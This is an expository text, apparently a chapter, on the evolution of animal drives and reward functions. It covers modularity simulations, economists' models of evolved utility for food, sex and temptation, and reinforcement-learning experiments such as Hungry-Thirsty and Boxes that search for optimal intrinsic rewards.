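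Mutations in real organisms typically affect fewer traits than Fisher's model assumes. Günter Wagner and his co-workers examined 70 features of the mouse skeleton and identified 102 regions of the genome that affect them. According to the news report *Study questions 'cost of complexity' in evolution* (2008), each region affected a fairly small subset of the features, and regions that affected more features also had larger effects on each one. Orr's calculation assumes that mutations affecting more traits have smaller effects on each one, so it may overstate the cost of complexity for mice. These findings are about bones, so they are only indirect evidence about drives.

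### Simulations of how modules evolve

A modular animal gains nothing from its distant descendants' ability to adapt, so something else must have made modularity common, or at least started it off. Simulations have suggested two possible causes.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, evolved circuits made of simple logic gates. Each circuit received two pairs of inputs. One goal was to output "true" if the two inputs differed in both pairs, and another was to output "true" if they differed in at least one pair. When the goal stayed the same, the evolved circuits worked but had no clear parts. When the researchers switched between the goals every 20 generations, the circuits evolved a separate part for each pair. Both goals require the same two comparisons, so after each switch evolution only had to change how the circuit combined the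 results. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied this process in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

This explanation works only if the environment keeps recombining the same problems. Animals face something like this, since some years are dry, some bring many predators, and some are both. But Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) point out that the goals have to change often to keep a network modular, and that many traits face stable demands. For example, the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body segments form a well-known module, although the fly's need for segments is constant.

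In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested a simpler explanation, which is that nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. They evolved small neural networks that received input from an artificial retina of eight pixels. The task was to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right side, and a network's score was the percentage of the 256 possible patterns it classified correctly. In one version, selection depended on this score alone. In the other, selection also favoured shorter total wiring, but only a quarter of the time. Each version had 50 runs, with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

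Penalizing wiring made the networks more modular. On a standard measure, which compares the number of connections within modules with the number expected by chance, the median was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. The inputs from the left and right sides fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the others. The networks with the penalty also performed better, with the median network answering every pattern correctly, compared with 98% without the penalty.

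Clune and colleagues then took networks with perfect scores and changed the task from requiring objects on both sides to requiring an object on either side. Networks that had evolved with a penalty on connections took a median of 3 generations to reach a perfect score again, compared with 65 for the others. For the reverse change, the medians were 12 and about 222. Modularity may not be the only reason the penalized networks adapted faster, because they also had fewer connections to get right.

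The researchers also tried mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them, but this did not make the networks modular. On a task that needed information from the whole retina at once, a penalty on connections still increased modularity, though less than on the original task. Penalizing connections can therefore produce some modularity even when the problem has no separate parts. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that the same penalty leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, which speeds up adaptation further.

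In these experiments, faster adaptation was a by-product of selection for less wiring. Networks with less wiring tended to be modular, and modular networks adapted quickly when the task changed. Clune and colleagues suggest that this by-product could be a starting point, and that selection for evolvability might then increase modularity further.

### Whether selection can favour evolvability

That suggestion is controversial because a gene's usefulness a thousand generations from now cannot help it spread today. Draghi and Wagner (2008) reply that selection can still appear to anticipate the future if the future resembles the past. If a lineage has repeatedly gone through salt shortages, the survivors may have inherited whatever made their salt appetite easy to adjust. The argument therefore depends on how well past environments predict later ones, which biologists can investigate.

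Günter Wagner showed in 1981 that evolvability can spread without competition between populations. If a gene makes useful mutations more likely elsewhere in the genome, then when one occurs and spreads, the gene spreads with it. This refutes another objection from critics, who argued that because only populations evolve, evolvability could spread only through competition between them, which is usually a weak force.

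However, Wagner and Altenberg explain that this process works only without recombination. In sexual species, recombination soon separates the gene from the useful mutations it helped to produce. This makes it easier for selection to favour a gene for its own effects, but harder to favour one for the improvements it makes possible in other genes.

Wagner and Altenberg also describe how modularity could bring a more immediate advantage. When one trait needs to change and the rest are already right, selection favours genes that suppress the side effects of the change. In a simulation with 100 genes and 200 individuals, this did alter how readily the traits varied, but it took about 4,000 generations, during which the trait under selection changed by about 14 standard deviations. Modularity could also accumulate as genomes acquire new genes, since a new gene is more likely to last if it improves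 one function without disturbing the others. They thought biologists did not yet know enough to say how plausible these routes were. Andreas Wagner (2022) still called it challenging to establish whether adaptive evolution can produce evolvability.

### Salt appetite and fear

If drives are modular, a mutation can strengthen or weaken one of them and leave the others mostly unchanged. Suppose a population of grazing animals moves inland, where the plants contain less sodium but the predators are as dangerous as before. Animals with a stronger appetite for salt will do better. If the mutations that strengthen it also reduce fear, predators will kill some of those animals on the way to a salt lick. A mutation that affects only salt appetite avoids this added risk.

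The benefit is smaller if several needs change together. Animals that reach an island with less salt, no predators and unfamiliar food might need to adjust most of their drives at once. A mutation that increased salt appetite and reduced fear could then improve both drives.

This argument supports drives that selection can adjust separately, but several kinds of brain would meet that requirement. The robot that adds its fuel deficit to twice its temperature error has only one reward, yet a designer can change the 2 to a 3 and leave everything else alone. An animal with a single reward could be just as modular if different genes set the weight of each need. The argument also applies only to animals that pursue fitness proxies. An animal could hardly learn from a reward given only for offspring, but that reward would not need adjusting when salt became scarce, because offspring would be worth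 as much as before.

There are good reasons to doubt how separate animals' drives really are. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is involved in the pursuit of food, water, sex and drugs, so a mutation that changed its action everywhere would probably affect several drives. The hormone angiotensin II increases both thirst and salt appetite. That overlap may be useful, since an animal that loses blood needs both water and salt. Selection is less likely to separate two drives if the needs behind them usually rise and fall together.

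Two drives that share a chemical can change separately, because a gene can be more active in one part of the brain than in another. The hormone vasopressin makes the kidneys retain water and affects attachment between mates in some voles. Miranda Lim and colleagues (2004) used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to one region of the forebrain in male meadow voles, which do not normally form lasting bonds. The males then preferred their partner to an unfamiliar female. A local change in a shared system can thus strengthen one motive, although the experiment does not show that natural mutations are usually so specific.

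Kristen Berendzen and colleagues (2023) bred prairie voles without working receptors for oxytocin, a hormone many researchers had considered essential to pair bonds. The voles still formed bonds, gave birth and cared for their young. Removing one widely shared receptor therefore does not always disable the drives associated with it, perhaps because other systems compensate during development.

Research on people has found more overlap. Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2021) combined genetic data from about 1.5 million people and found more than 500 regions of the genome associated with a general tendency behind several traits, including smoking, problem drinking, willingness to take risks and number of sexual partners. Some of this overlap may come from genes that affect self-control, which influence how people act on their desires more than the desires themselves. One behaviour can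 also lead to another, as when drinking leads to risky sex. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that each human drive has its own separate set of genes. Zhang (2023), in a review of pleiotropy, notes that a mutation may improve one trait and worsen another, which limits adaptation to a compromise between them.

Links between drives can also depend on circumstances. Alison Bell and Andrew Sih (2007) measured sticklebacks' boldness near a predator and their aggression towards other sticklebacks. The two were unrelated until the researchers exposed the fish to trout, which ate about half of them. Among the survivors, bolder fish were also more aggressive, partly because of which fish had died and partly because survivors had changed their behaviour. A correlation between two drives in one population is therefore poor evidence that the same genes must control both.

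Salt appetite and fear could have separate brain circuits even if selection had not favoured separate drives for the sake of adaptability. A brain uses different sensors to measure sodium in the blood and to detect a hawk, and selection for fewer and shorter connections might by itself keep most of the two circuits apart. Comparing related populations would be a better test than looking for separate circuits. If one population has lived with a shortage of salt for many generations but faces the same predators as the other, biologists could raise animals from both under identical conditions and measure the two drives. A difference in salt appetite without a difference in fear would show that evolution can change one drive without changing the other.

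## 2001 to 2014: why utility attaches to food and sex and not only to offspring

Economists describe choice with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and they assume that people choose whatever they expect to bring the highest number. Most economists take this function as given, but around 2000 a few began to ask which utility function natural selection would have favoured. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, borrowed an idea from the game theorist Ken Binmore and treated this as a principal-agent problem. In the usual version, the owner of a firm (the principal) writes a contract for a manager (the agent), who knows more about the daily business. In the biological version, natural selection is the principal, the animal is the agent, and the animal's utility function takes the place of the contract. An inherited utility function of this kind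 is the same thing as a primary reward function.

The arrangement makes sense if the animal and its genes each carry information that the other lacks. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe an animal that must choose which foods to look for and where. If the chance of finding each food in each place stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix the best behaviour directly. If the good places change faster than genes can, the animal has to find them itself, but it still gains from inheriting a measure of what each food is worth.

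Robson adds that such a measure is more compact than fixed rules for choosing. With 20 foods, an animal would need 190 rules, one for each pair, but only 20 utilities. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that innate behaviour need not work pair by pair. Even if Robson is right, compactness explains only why an animal should have a utility function. Utility could still attach only to offspring, and the animal could learn what food is worth from its effect on them.

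### Too few births to learn from

Robson argues that no animal has enough offspring to learn from. In a population of stable size, each couple raises two on average, so an individual's own births give it very little evidence about which of its choices were better.

Robson and Robalino illustrate this with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An animal tries each option once and then commits to the one that produced more, choosing at random after a tie. It commits to the worse option a third of the time. An animal born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. Not counting the trials, it can expect 15/9 offspring, against 14/9 for the animal that experiments. If offspring inherit their parent's type, the numbers of the type born preferring A double relative to the other type in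 about ten generations.

Real choices often make less difference than this, as in the earlier example of two diets, where an observer had to follow about 800 people on each. A similar calculation for offspring, which is not Robson's, allows a comparison with learning from food. If two diets lead to 2.0 and 2.2 expected offspring, and the actual numbers follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

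n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.0 + 2.2) / 0.2² ≈ 820

lifetimes on each diet. (With a variance of 2.0 for both diets, the answer is about 780.)

The same formula applies to food. If two patches yield 2.0 and 2.2 berries per visit, an animal again needs about 820 visits to each to tell which is better, but it can make them in twelve weeks at ten visits a day to each patch. If the patches yield 2 and 3 berries per visit, about 40 visits to each are enough. Learning from meals takes as many samples as learning from offspring, but the animal gets a sample at every meal.

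Knowing which patch has more berries is useful only if berries are good for the animal, and it cannot learn whether they are from the births of its own offspring. Its taste for berries reflects what happened to a great many ancestors. Robson compares this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose scores for positions could come from analyzing many complete games, just as a taste for sugar comes from many ancestors' complete lives.

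A more formal paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001), considers an animal that repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The animal's utility for each amount of food matches the rate at which that amount produces offspring. This lets the animal find the better option with a simple rule. As Vromen describes it, the animal alternates between the options, keeps a running total of the difference in utility, and settles on one option when its lead passes a set level. Robson also showed that any rule that does as well as possible whatever the payoffs must behave as if it used this utility function. Later simulations of evolving reward functions supported the general point that rewards for things other than offspring can raise fitness.

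### Credit for a birth

The calculation above overstates how well an animal could learn from births, because it treats each lifetime as a test of one choice. But a birth follows thousands of meals, fights and journeys, and even sex would be hard to identify as its cause. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter between humans leads to a birth about 2% of the time. People who received a reward only at a birth would have to connect it with one encounter nine months earlier, when on average about 49 others had not led to a birth.

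An innate pleasure in sex gives immediate feedback on nearly every occasion. It also makes other behavior, such as courtship, easier to learn, because the animal can learn courtship's value from the sex that sometimes follows without having to trace the connection to a birth. This splits one long credit assignment problem into two shorter ones, and selection has already solved the one that links sex to births.

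The problem of what to eat is likewise split between inheritance and learning. Samuelson and Swinkels note that trial and error is too slow a way to learn how particular nutrients affect a baby's health. With an inherited appetite for those nutrients, a person only has to learn where to find them, and gets feedback at each meal.

Vromen objects that Robson assumes what he set out to explain. The animal in Robson's formal model already feels utility and can keep running totals, though Robson himself thinks that preferences evolved before much intelligence did. This is a fair criticism of his evolutionary history, but it does not affect the statistics, since an animal with a better memory still has only a few offspring to remember. Neither Robson's argument nor Cosmides and Tooby's argument about what one lifetime can reveal applies to an animal born knowing what usually raises fitness, such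 as the imaginary creature in Yudkowsky's essay.

### An agent that already wants to reproduce

Samuelson and Swinkels start from a creature much closer to that one, an agent that wants to reproduce and has beliefs about how to do so. They ask whether selection would still favour a liking for anything else.

The agent faces an option, such as a chance to eat, which it can accept or reject. If it accepts, it succeeds (that is, it survives and reproduces) with probability *p*, and if it rejects, with probability *q*. Both probabilities vary from one situation to the next. The agent observes only a noisy signal of each, s_p and s_q, and a rule φ turns any signal into an estimate. Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Accepting has a utility *y* of its own, whatever happens afterwards. The agent therefore accepts if

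y + φ(s_p) > φ(s_q)

If *y* is 0, the agent eats only because it believes that eating will help it reproduce. If *y* is positive, it also likes eating.

The crucial assumption is that the agent must interpret every signal by the same rule, although some signals are more reliable than others. Several years of plenty are weak evidence about whether there will be a famine next year, while a herd that has changed its route for two years may well have changed it for good. An ideal agent would therefore change its mind slowly about famine and quickly about herds. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that mutation and selection cannot easily build this kind of knowledge into a brain. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, but an innate understanding of vitamin A would take many changes. If selection could supply all such knowledge, the agent would do best with a utility only for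 success.

Let δ be the agent's estimate of the advantage of accepting, φ(s_p) − φ(s_q), and let Δ be the true advantage, p − q. The agent accepts whenever δ is greater than −y. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best *y* satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

When the agent is exactly undecided, accepting should on average be as good as rejecting. If it is not, a small change in *y* would improve the agent's choices.

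So *y* = 0 is best if the agent reads its signals flawlessly, because the options are then equally good on average whenever it thinks they are. An agent that misreads its signals might also do best with *y* = 0 if its errors happened to cancel out exactly where it is undecided, but almost any change in the environment would upset that balance. Samuelson and Swinkels therefore conclude that *y* = 0 is best "generically" only for a flawless reader, meaning that exceptions depend on coincidence. In one kind of exception, equal signals always mean equal chances of success, so an agent can misjudge both chances and still rank them correctly.

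In one of their examples, rejecting leads to success a third of the time (*q* = 1/3), but the agent's signal about *q* is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows *p* exactly, and *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best *y* is 1/3. Averaged over all possible signals, an agent with *y* = 0 succeeds 50% of the time and an agent with *y* = 1/3 about 52.5%. An agent that knew *q* would succeed 55.6% of the time, so liking the act recovers a little less than half of what the agent loses by not knowing *q*.

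### Errors at the margin

The best *y* can differ from the agent's typical error. Suppose that when the agent estimates an advantage of δ for accepting, the true advantage is on average 0.08 + 0.5δ. (This meets the model's only requirement, that the true advantage does not fall as the estimate rises.) When the agent thinks the options are equal, accepting is better by 0.08 on average. But a *y* of 0.08 is too small, because an agent with that *y* is undecided when δ is −0.08, and accepting is still better there by 0.04. The true advantage reaches zero when δ is −0.16, so the best *y* is 0.16. In general, if the true advantage is a + bδ and both constants are positive, the best *y* is a/b.

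Selection can even favour extra utility for an act that the agent already overrates on average. In the same example, suppose that the agent's estimates average 0.4. The true advantage then averages 0.28, so the agent is too optimistic by 0.12 on average, but the best *y* is still 0.16. The agent accepts anyway when its estimate is high, so the extra utility changes its behaviour only in close cases, where its estimates are too pessimistic.

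The constant *b* measures how informative the agent's estimate is about the true advantage. If *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the best *y* rises from 0.16 to 0.8, which is almost as high as the utility of reproducing. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't put off blinking or coughing for long. Our ancestors must rarely have had a good reason to wait longer. But if an animal fully understands the consequences of an act, the act needs no utility of its own, however important it is.

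Samuelson and Swinkels explain some fears in a similar way. Suppose a swamp contains poisonous snakes, and a visitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise notices nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is twice as dangerous, but someone who wrongly thinks it safe will almost certainly fall ill, survive and stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp safe gets no warning and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 visits. A fear of snakes that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful than a similar fear of mushrooms. They offer this as an explanation of a familiar difference between the two fears but do not test it.

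### The steak on the table

The model's most surprising result concerns options that people turn down. A hunter deciding whether to set out for meat may know a good deal about the dangers of the trip, but the same person looking at a cooked steak knows much less about whether the next famine will make the extra fat worth having. Selection should therefore favour a strong urge to eat the steak but leave the decision to hunt mostly to the hunter's judgement, and one fixed liking for steak cannot produce both.

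Samuelson and Swinkels propose that selection solved this with a second utility, *z*, which the agent receives for refusing a salient option, meaning one that reliably stimulates the senses. The agent's incentive to eat is then *y* for meat it still has to hunt and *y* − *z* for meat on the table. In one of their numerical examples, the best incentive is 1/8 when the option is out of sight and 3/8 when it is present. This makes *y* 1/8 and *z* −1/4, so refusing visible food lowers the agent's utility by a quarter of the utility of reproducing.

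This is a plausible account of temptation. Someone saving their appetite for dinner would like the cashews to stay in the pantry. Once the cashews are on the coffee table, eating them is more pleasant than looking at them. Many economists explain such conflicts by present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards. But Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a dieter may avoid a steakhouse even if certain to order the salad. Present bias alone does not obviously explain this choice, which makes sense if resisting the steak is itself unpleasant.

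Their evidence, however, consists mostly of everyday examples like these. The model also allows the opposite of temptation. If selection favoured discouraging an act most strongly when it was within reach, *z* would be positive and refusing would feel good. They expect temptation to be more common because people usually know less about the effects of consuming something than about how to get it, but they measure neither kind of knowledge.

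### Dividing knowledge between ancestors and individual

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion with an agent that reasons correctly from incomplete information. The agent observes only local facts, *t*, such as the position and strength of the prey. It does not observe facts that stay constant over evolutionary time, *s*, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy, but selection can respond to them.

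An agent that was also born knowing *s* would do best to care only about offspring. If utility could depend on every detail of *t*, selection could attach a reward to the right act in each situation, and the agent would have nothing to work out. Rayo and Robson find neither case realistic. No one is born knowing that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children, although people seem to like the smell of well-matched mates. An animal that can draw its own conclusions from local facts is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of innate instructions.

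They therefore study an agent that does not know *s* and whose utility does not depend on *t*. Under certain conditions (for example, that doing more of one act never makes another less worthwhile) they prove that such an agent can still choose as well as if it knew both. It needs a utility function of the form

U = F + α₁(x₁, s) + α₂(x₂, s) + …

Here F is fitness, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two acts, and each α is an inherited liking for or dislike of one act. A utility function that contained only F would almost never lead to the best choice.

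In an invented example, an animal has to decide how much fat to store, and its fitness falls with the square of the distance from an ideal amount that it does not know. The estimate from local signs is 6 units. The estimate from its ancestors' experience is 10 and is three times as precise, so the best choice is 9, three quarters of the way from 6 to 10. An animal that wanted only offspring and knew only the local signs would store 6. It will store 9 if it also has an innate dislike of departing from 10 that counts three times as much as its concern for fitness. If the local estimate were instead three times as precise as the ancestral one, the dislike should count only a third as much as the concern for fitness, and the animal would store 7.

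Rayo and Robson apply the idea to hikers on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers. They say rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many. They argue that inherited experience of large carnivores is precise and that there is rarely a good reason to approach one. In their view, people often have good reasons to cross a river and can judge the crossing for themselves. This is an anecdote, and the argument about snakes and mushrooms might explain it equally well.

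In both models the agent still wants offspring, among other things. This assumption does not suit a fish, which does not know that it can have offspring. Rayo and Robson note that their formula is not unique, so the assumption can be dropped. Fitness depends on the agent's acts and the state of the world, and a utility function defined only on those can lead to the same choices. This version fits most animals better, and in it all utility comes from innate rewards.

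### Whether strong urges mark important acts

A revised version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013), also argues that how strongly people want something depends on how ignorant they are of its significance. This contradicts the common view that people want things in proportion to those things' contribution to fitness.

The AI researchers Korb and Brumley (2015) dispute this conclusion in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* They accept what they call Gap Theory, the idea that utility makes up the difference between how good an act is and how good the agent thinks it is. But they reject the claim, which they attribute to the economists, that an act's utility is uncorrelated with its value for fitness. They argue that errors of prediction need not be random. If animals underestimate both the benefits of good acts and the harm of bad ones, utility that fills these gaps will make the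 good acts pleasant and the bad ones unpleasant.

Samuelson and Swinkels wrote that an option with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, which follows from the formula a/b, and gave the urge to flee dangerous animals as an example. They did not make the claim that Korb and Brumley reject. The criticism fits Rayo and Robson's wording better, but even there, people might be most ignorant about the acts that matter most, in which case strong preferences would still go with important acts.

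Korb and Brumley also ran a simulation in which agents on a grid chose between two acts with fixed chances of producing offspring. Each agent inherited a utility for one of the acts, with small mutations. The correlation between this utility and the number of offspring averaged about 0.012 in one setting and −0.012 in another, which accounts for less than 0.02% of the variation. These correlations also come from comparing agents that differ in how much they like the same act, whereas the dispute is about whether better acts carry more utility. And in the setting with the positive correlation, the agents underestimated both acts by the same amount, so utility had no difference in error to correct.

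The fixed chances are another problem. If one act is always better, any utility high enough to make the agent choose it works equally well, so the exact level that evolves means little. In a second experiment, agents that predicted accurately from the start evolved an average utility of about 0.74 for one act, although under Gap Theory they need none. Samuelson and Swinkels had set aside the case of fixed chances as trivial, because selection then only has to reward the right act.

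Korb and Brumley's argument from history is stronger. Like Yudkowsky, they think feelings guided animals long before foresight did, and they infer that the first utilities had to favour acts that raised fitness. This is compatible with the economists' model. An agent with no useful information about an act should simply do it if it is good on average, so the best *y* is any value large enough to make the agent act. As the agent's information improves, the best *y* usually falls. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, it falls from at least 1 when the signal about the act is useless to 2/3 when the signal is exact. It is an open question whether human pleasures have weakened in this way as foresight improved. The question cannot be settled with Korb and Brumley's simulation, because nothing in it selects against a utility that is higher than necessary.

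### How many things to value

The economists give good reasons why some acts should carry utility, but their models do not determine how many separate drives an animal should have. Samuelson and Swinkels mostly consider a single act. Rayo and Robson allow any number of acts, each with its own term, but they choose that number in advance. They take their examples of innate pleasures from existing lists, including the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 1789 list of 26 simple pleasures and pains. Robson's small-sample argument requires rewards more frequent than births, and a single reward for food would meet that requirement.

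Samuelson and Swinkels come closest to a test for whether an act needs its own reward. Utility should cover only the part of an act's value that the animal's knowledge and its other utilities leave out. Courtship may need no reward of its own if the animal likes sex and can learn what leads to it. Salt is different because a reward for calories would not lead an animal to seek sodium when the plants it eats are rich in energy but poor in sodium, and the animal could not work out what was missing from how many offspring it had. More utilities would let an animal's choices fit its circumstances more closely, but they think selection can attach utility to only a limited set of things, partly because ways of getting food change too quickly. They do not calculate that limit.

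All these models also add the utility of eating to the utility of reproducing, which assumes that the agent compares its options on one scale. Vromen points to the alternative from evolutionary psychology, a mind made of many specialised mechanisms that need not share a scale. Frequent rewards for food and sex would help either kind of mind learn, so Robson's argument gives no reason to prefer one design over the other.

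## 1991 to 2025: simulated evolution of reward functions

The economists' models include little about how an animal learns during its life. Computer scientists can study this in simulations, where they give an artificial agent a reward function, let it learn for a lifetime, and measure its fitness at the end. They then repeat this with other reward functions.

David Ackley and Michael Littman published an early simulation of this kind in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Each agent inherited two neural networks. One controlled the agent's actions and changed as the agent learned. The other rated how good the agent's situation was and stayed fixed for life. Evolution set the initial connection strengths in both networks, so the agents' goals evolved along with their behaviour.

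In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) looked for a more general account. They regarded Ackley and Littman's inherited judgements as an evolved form of secondary reward, and asked which primary rewards selection should favour. Their answer is the optimal reward function described earlier, which gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. To search for it, a researcher must specify the agent, the environments, the measure of fitness and the set of reward functions to choose from. If that set includes a reward for fitness itself, the best function in the set must do at least as well as that reward. The experiments examined whether another function could do better and, if so, what it would reward.

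### Hungry-Thirsty

Their first world, Hungry-Thirsty, is a 6-by-6 grid. Walls with gaps in them divide it into four 3-by-3 rooms. During each life, one corner always has food and another always has water, but these corners vary randomly between lives. The agent can eat, drink or move in four directions, although a move sometimes fails. Eating stops its hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst for longer, with a 10% chance on each later step that thirst returns. The agent cannot eat while thirsty.

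An agent lives for 75,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of those steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not directly increase fitness, but an agent that never drinks will soon be unable to eat.

The agent used Q-learning, a standard method for estimating how much discounted reward will follow from each action in each situation. It could sense its position, hunger and thirst. The reward depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such functions. For each one, they simulated lives in randomly chosen environments and averaged the fitness, using the learning rate and amount of random exploration that worked best for that function. The search was exhaustive and involved no inheritance or mutation, but it shows which of these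 reward functions selection would favour.

The best one gave these rewards on each step:

| | Hungry | Not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| **Thirsty** | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| **Not thirsty** | −0.01 | 0.5 |

The 1.0 probably matters little, because an agent can be fed and thirsty only if its thirst returns just as it eats, which happens at about one meal in ten. The agent was hungry most of the time, and while it was hungry, thirst lowered its reward by an extra 0.04 per step. A drink kept thirst away for ten steps on average, so it avoided about 0.4 in penalties, slightly less than the usual reward for a meal. The best reward function therefore made water valuable in itself.

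Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-only reward penalised thirst in this way. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties helped. With a penalty of 0.4, a drink would have been worth about eight meals. Reward functions that valued water too highly kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life but left it too little time to eat.

Singh and colleagues compared these results with two kinds of reward based only on fitness. One gave a positive number when the agent was fed and 0 otherwise, and agents with this reward did very badly. The other could also penalize every step on which the agent was hungry. The penalty probably helped because the agent's estimates of how good each action is start near 0. If ordinary steps are penalized, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores.

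An agent rewarded only for eating could have learned to drink, because value spreads backwards from the food to the water. The world had only 144 situations (36 squares times four combinations of hunger and thirst), so the agent had time to try each of the six actions in each situation about 87 times. Even so, many reward functions that penalised thirst led to higher fitness throughout the agent's life than rewarding eating alone. Robson's argument about too few births does not explain this, because the agent was rewarded for fitness at every meal.

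As in the economists' account, the value of water was innate, but the agents still had to learn where to find it. They also had to learn where the food was, and they ended up walking back and forth between the two.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used a method closer to natural selection. He evolved small computer programs that calculated a reward from facts about the agent's situation. Programs that used only hunger and thirst led to higher fitness than the best of the 3,240 functions, because they could produce values that the earlier search had skipped. Programs that could also use the agent's position did slightly better still, though they lagged behind for about the first ten generations. Niekum then added up to four random numbers as irrelevant inputs, and this slowed evolution only a little. Evolution can therefore find out which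 facts to reward as well as how much to reward them, at least in a world this small. Niekum does not show the winning programs, so it is unclear how position helped. (Researchers later used Hungry-Thirsty to test how well people design rewards.)

### A reward for opening boxes

The second world has the same grid, but with two boxes in place of the food and water. Their corners again vary from life to life. A closed box contains prey. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, then opens fully and the prey escapes, so the agent has to eat immediately after opening it. An open box has a 10% chance of closing on each step, and once closed it contains prey again. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness.

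Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The agent could not directly raise its fitness during that period, much as a young animal cannot yet reproduce.

In the condition with empty boxes, the best reward function gave a fed agent 0.5 if both boxes were open and 0.3 if one was. A hungry agent received −0.01 if a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box gave it an extra 0.04 for one step. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives learning to reach and open the boxes, and they ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best reward function based only on fitness did not begin to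 learn that opening boxes leads to food until step 10,000.

A reward for opening boxes also helped when food was available from the start. For that condition, Singh and colleagues list values that include 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box and 0.7 for being fed with both boxes open. The reward for a half-open box was larger than in the condition with empty boxes, so it did more than prepare the agent for later life.

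Agents with the best reward function went back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other one usually takes less time. Agents rewarded only for fitness mostly waited beside one box. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often than the best one did, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

Psychologists would call the agents' behaviour in the first 10,000 steps intrinsically motivated, because the agents opened boxes without getting anything for it. Singh and colleagues argue that such motives differ from hunger only in degree. Sex is more closely connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. Their experiment is weaker evidence about curiosity in general, because the agents evolved a reward for opening boxes after the researchers had allowed the reward to depend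 on boxes and given the agents little else to explore.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute such results to the agent's limits. In Boxes, the main limit is how long the agent lives. With unlimited time and an environment that never changed, Q-learning would find the best behaviour even if only eating were rewarded. An extra reward helps because the agent dies long before it could learn that behaviour without one.

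To test this explanation, Sorg and colleagues varied one limit on an agent, the number of steps ahead it could plan. The agent, a bird, lives in a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see where the worm is and learns how its actions change its situation. But if the worm is more steps away than the bird can plan, a reward for eating gives it no guidance, and it moves at random.

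The researchers allowed the reward to include a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same situation. The bonus was

1 − 1/c

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. The bonus is 0 for an action from the previous step, 0.5 for one from two steps ago, and close to 1 for one from long ago. For each planning depth, the researchers then looked for the best balance between this bonus and the reward for eating.

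A bird that could not plan at all acted randomly whatever its reward. For birds that could plan a few steps ahead, the bonus helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further. Once a bird could plan eight steps ahead, the most this world required, the bonus no longer helped, and a reward only for eating worked as well as any other.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for unbounded agents in general. They define an unbounded agent as the best of all possible rules for choosing actions based on past experience, so it is hard to see how a different reward could improve on it. But meeting this definition would take much more than fast thinking, because the agent would have to start life with the best possible way of learning about its environment. Yudkowsky imagines a similar creature in his essay, one that cares only about fitness.

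Poor perception and memory can do more harm than planning only a short way ahead. In another version of the bird's world, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when it was on the same square. Singh and colleagues report that over lives of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm on average, while birds that moved at random ate about 60. The birds rewarded only for eating did so badly because they treated what they could currently see as all there was to know. They expected worms where they had found them before, and most got stuck.

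With the best reward function, the birds ate about 409 worms. That function gave the bonus for neglected actions almost seven times the weight of eating. The bonus sent the birds from corridor to corridor, which partly made up for their inability to remember where they had looked. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, a bird that could remember which corridors it had checked ate about 55% more than the bird with the bonus.

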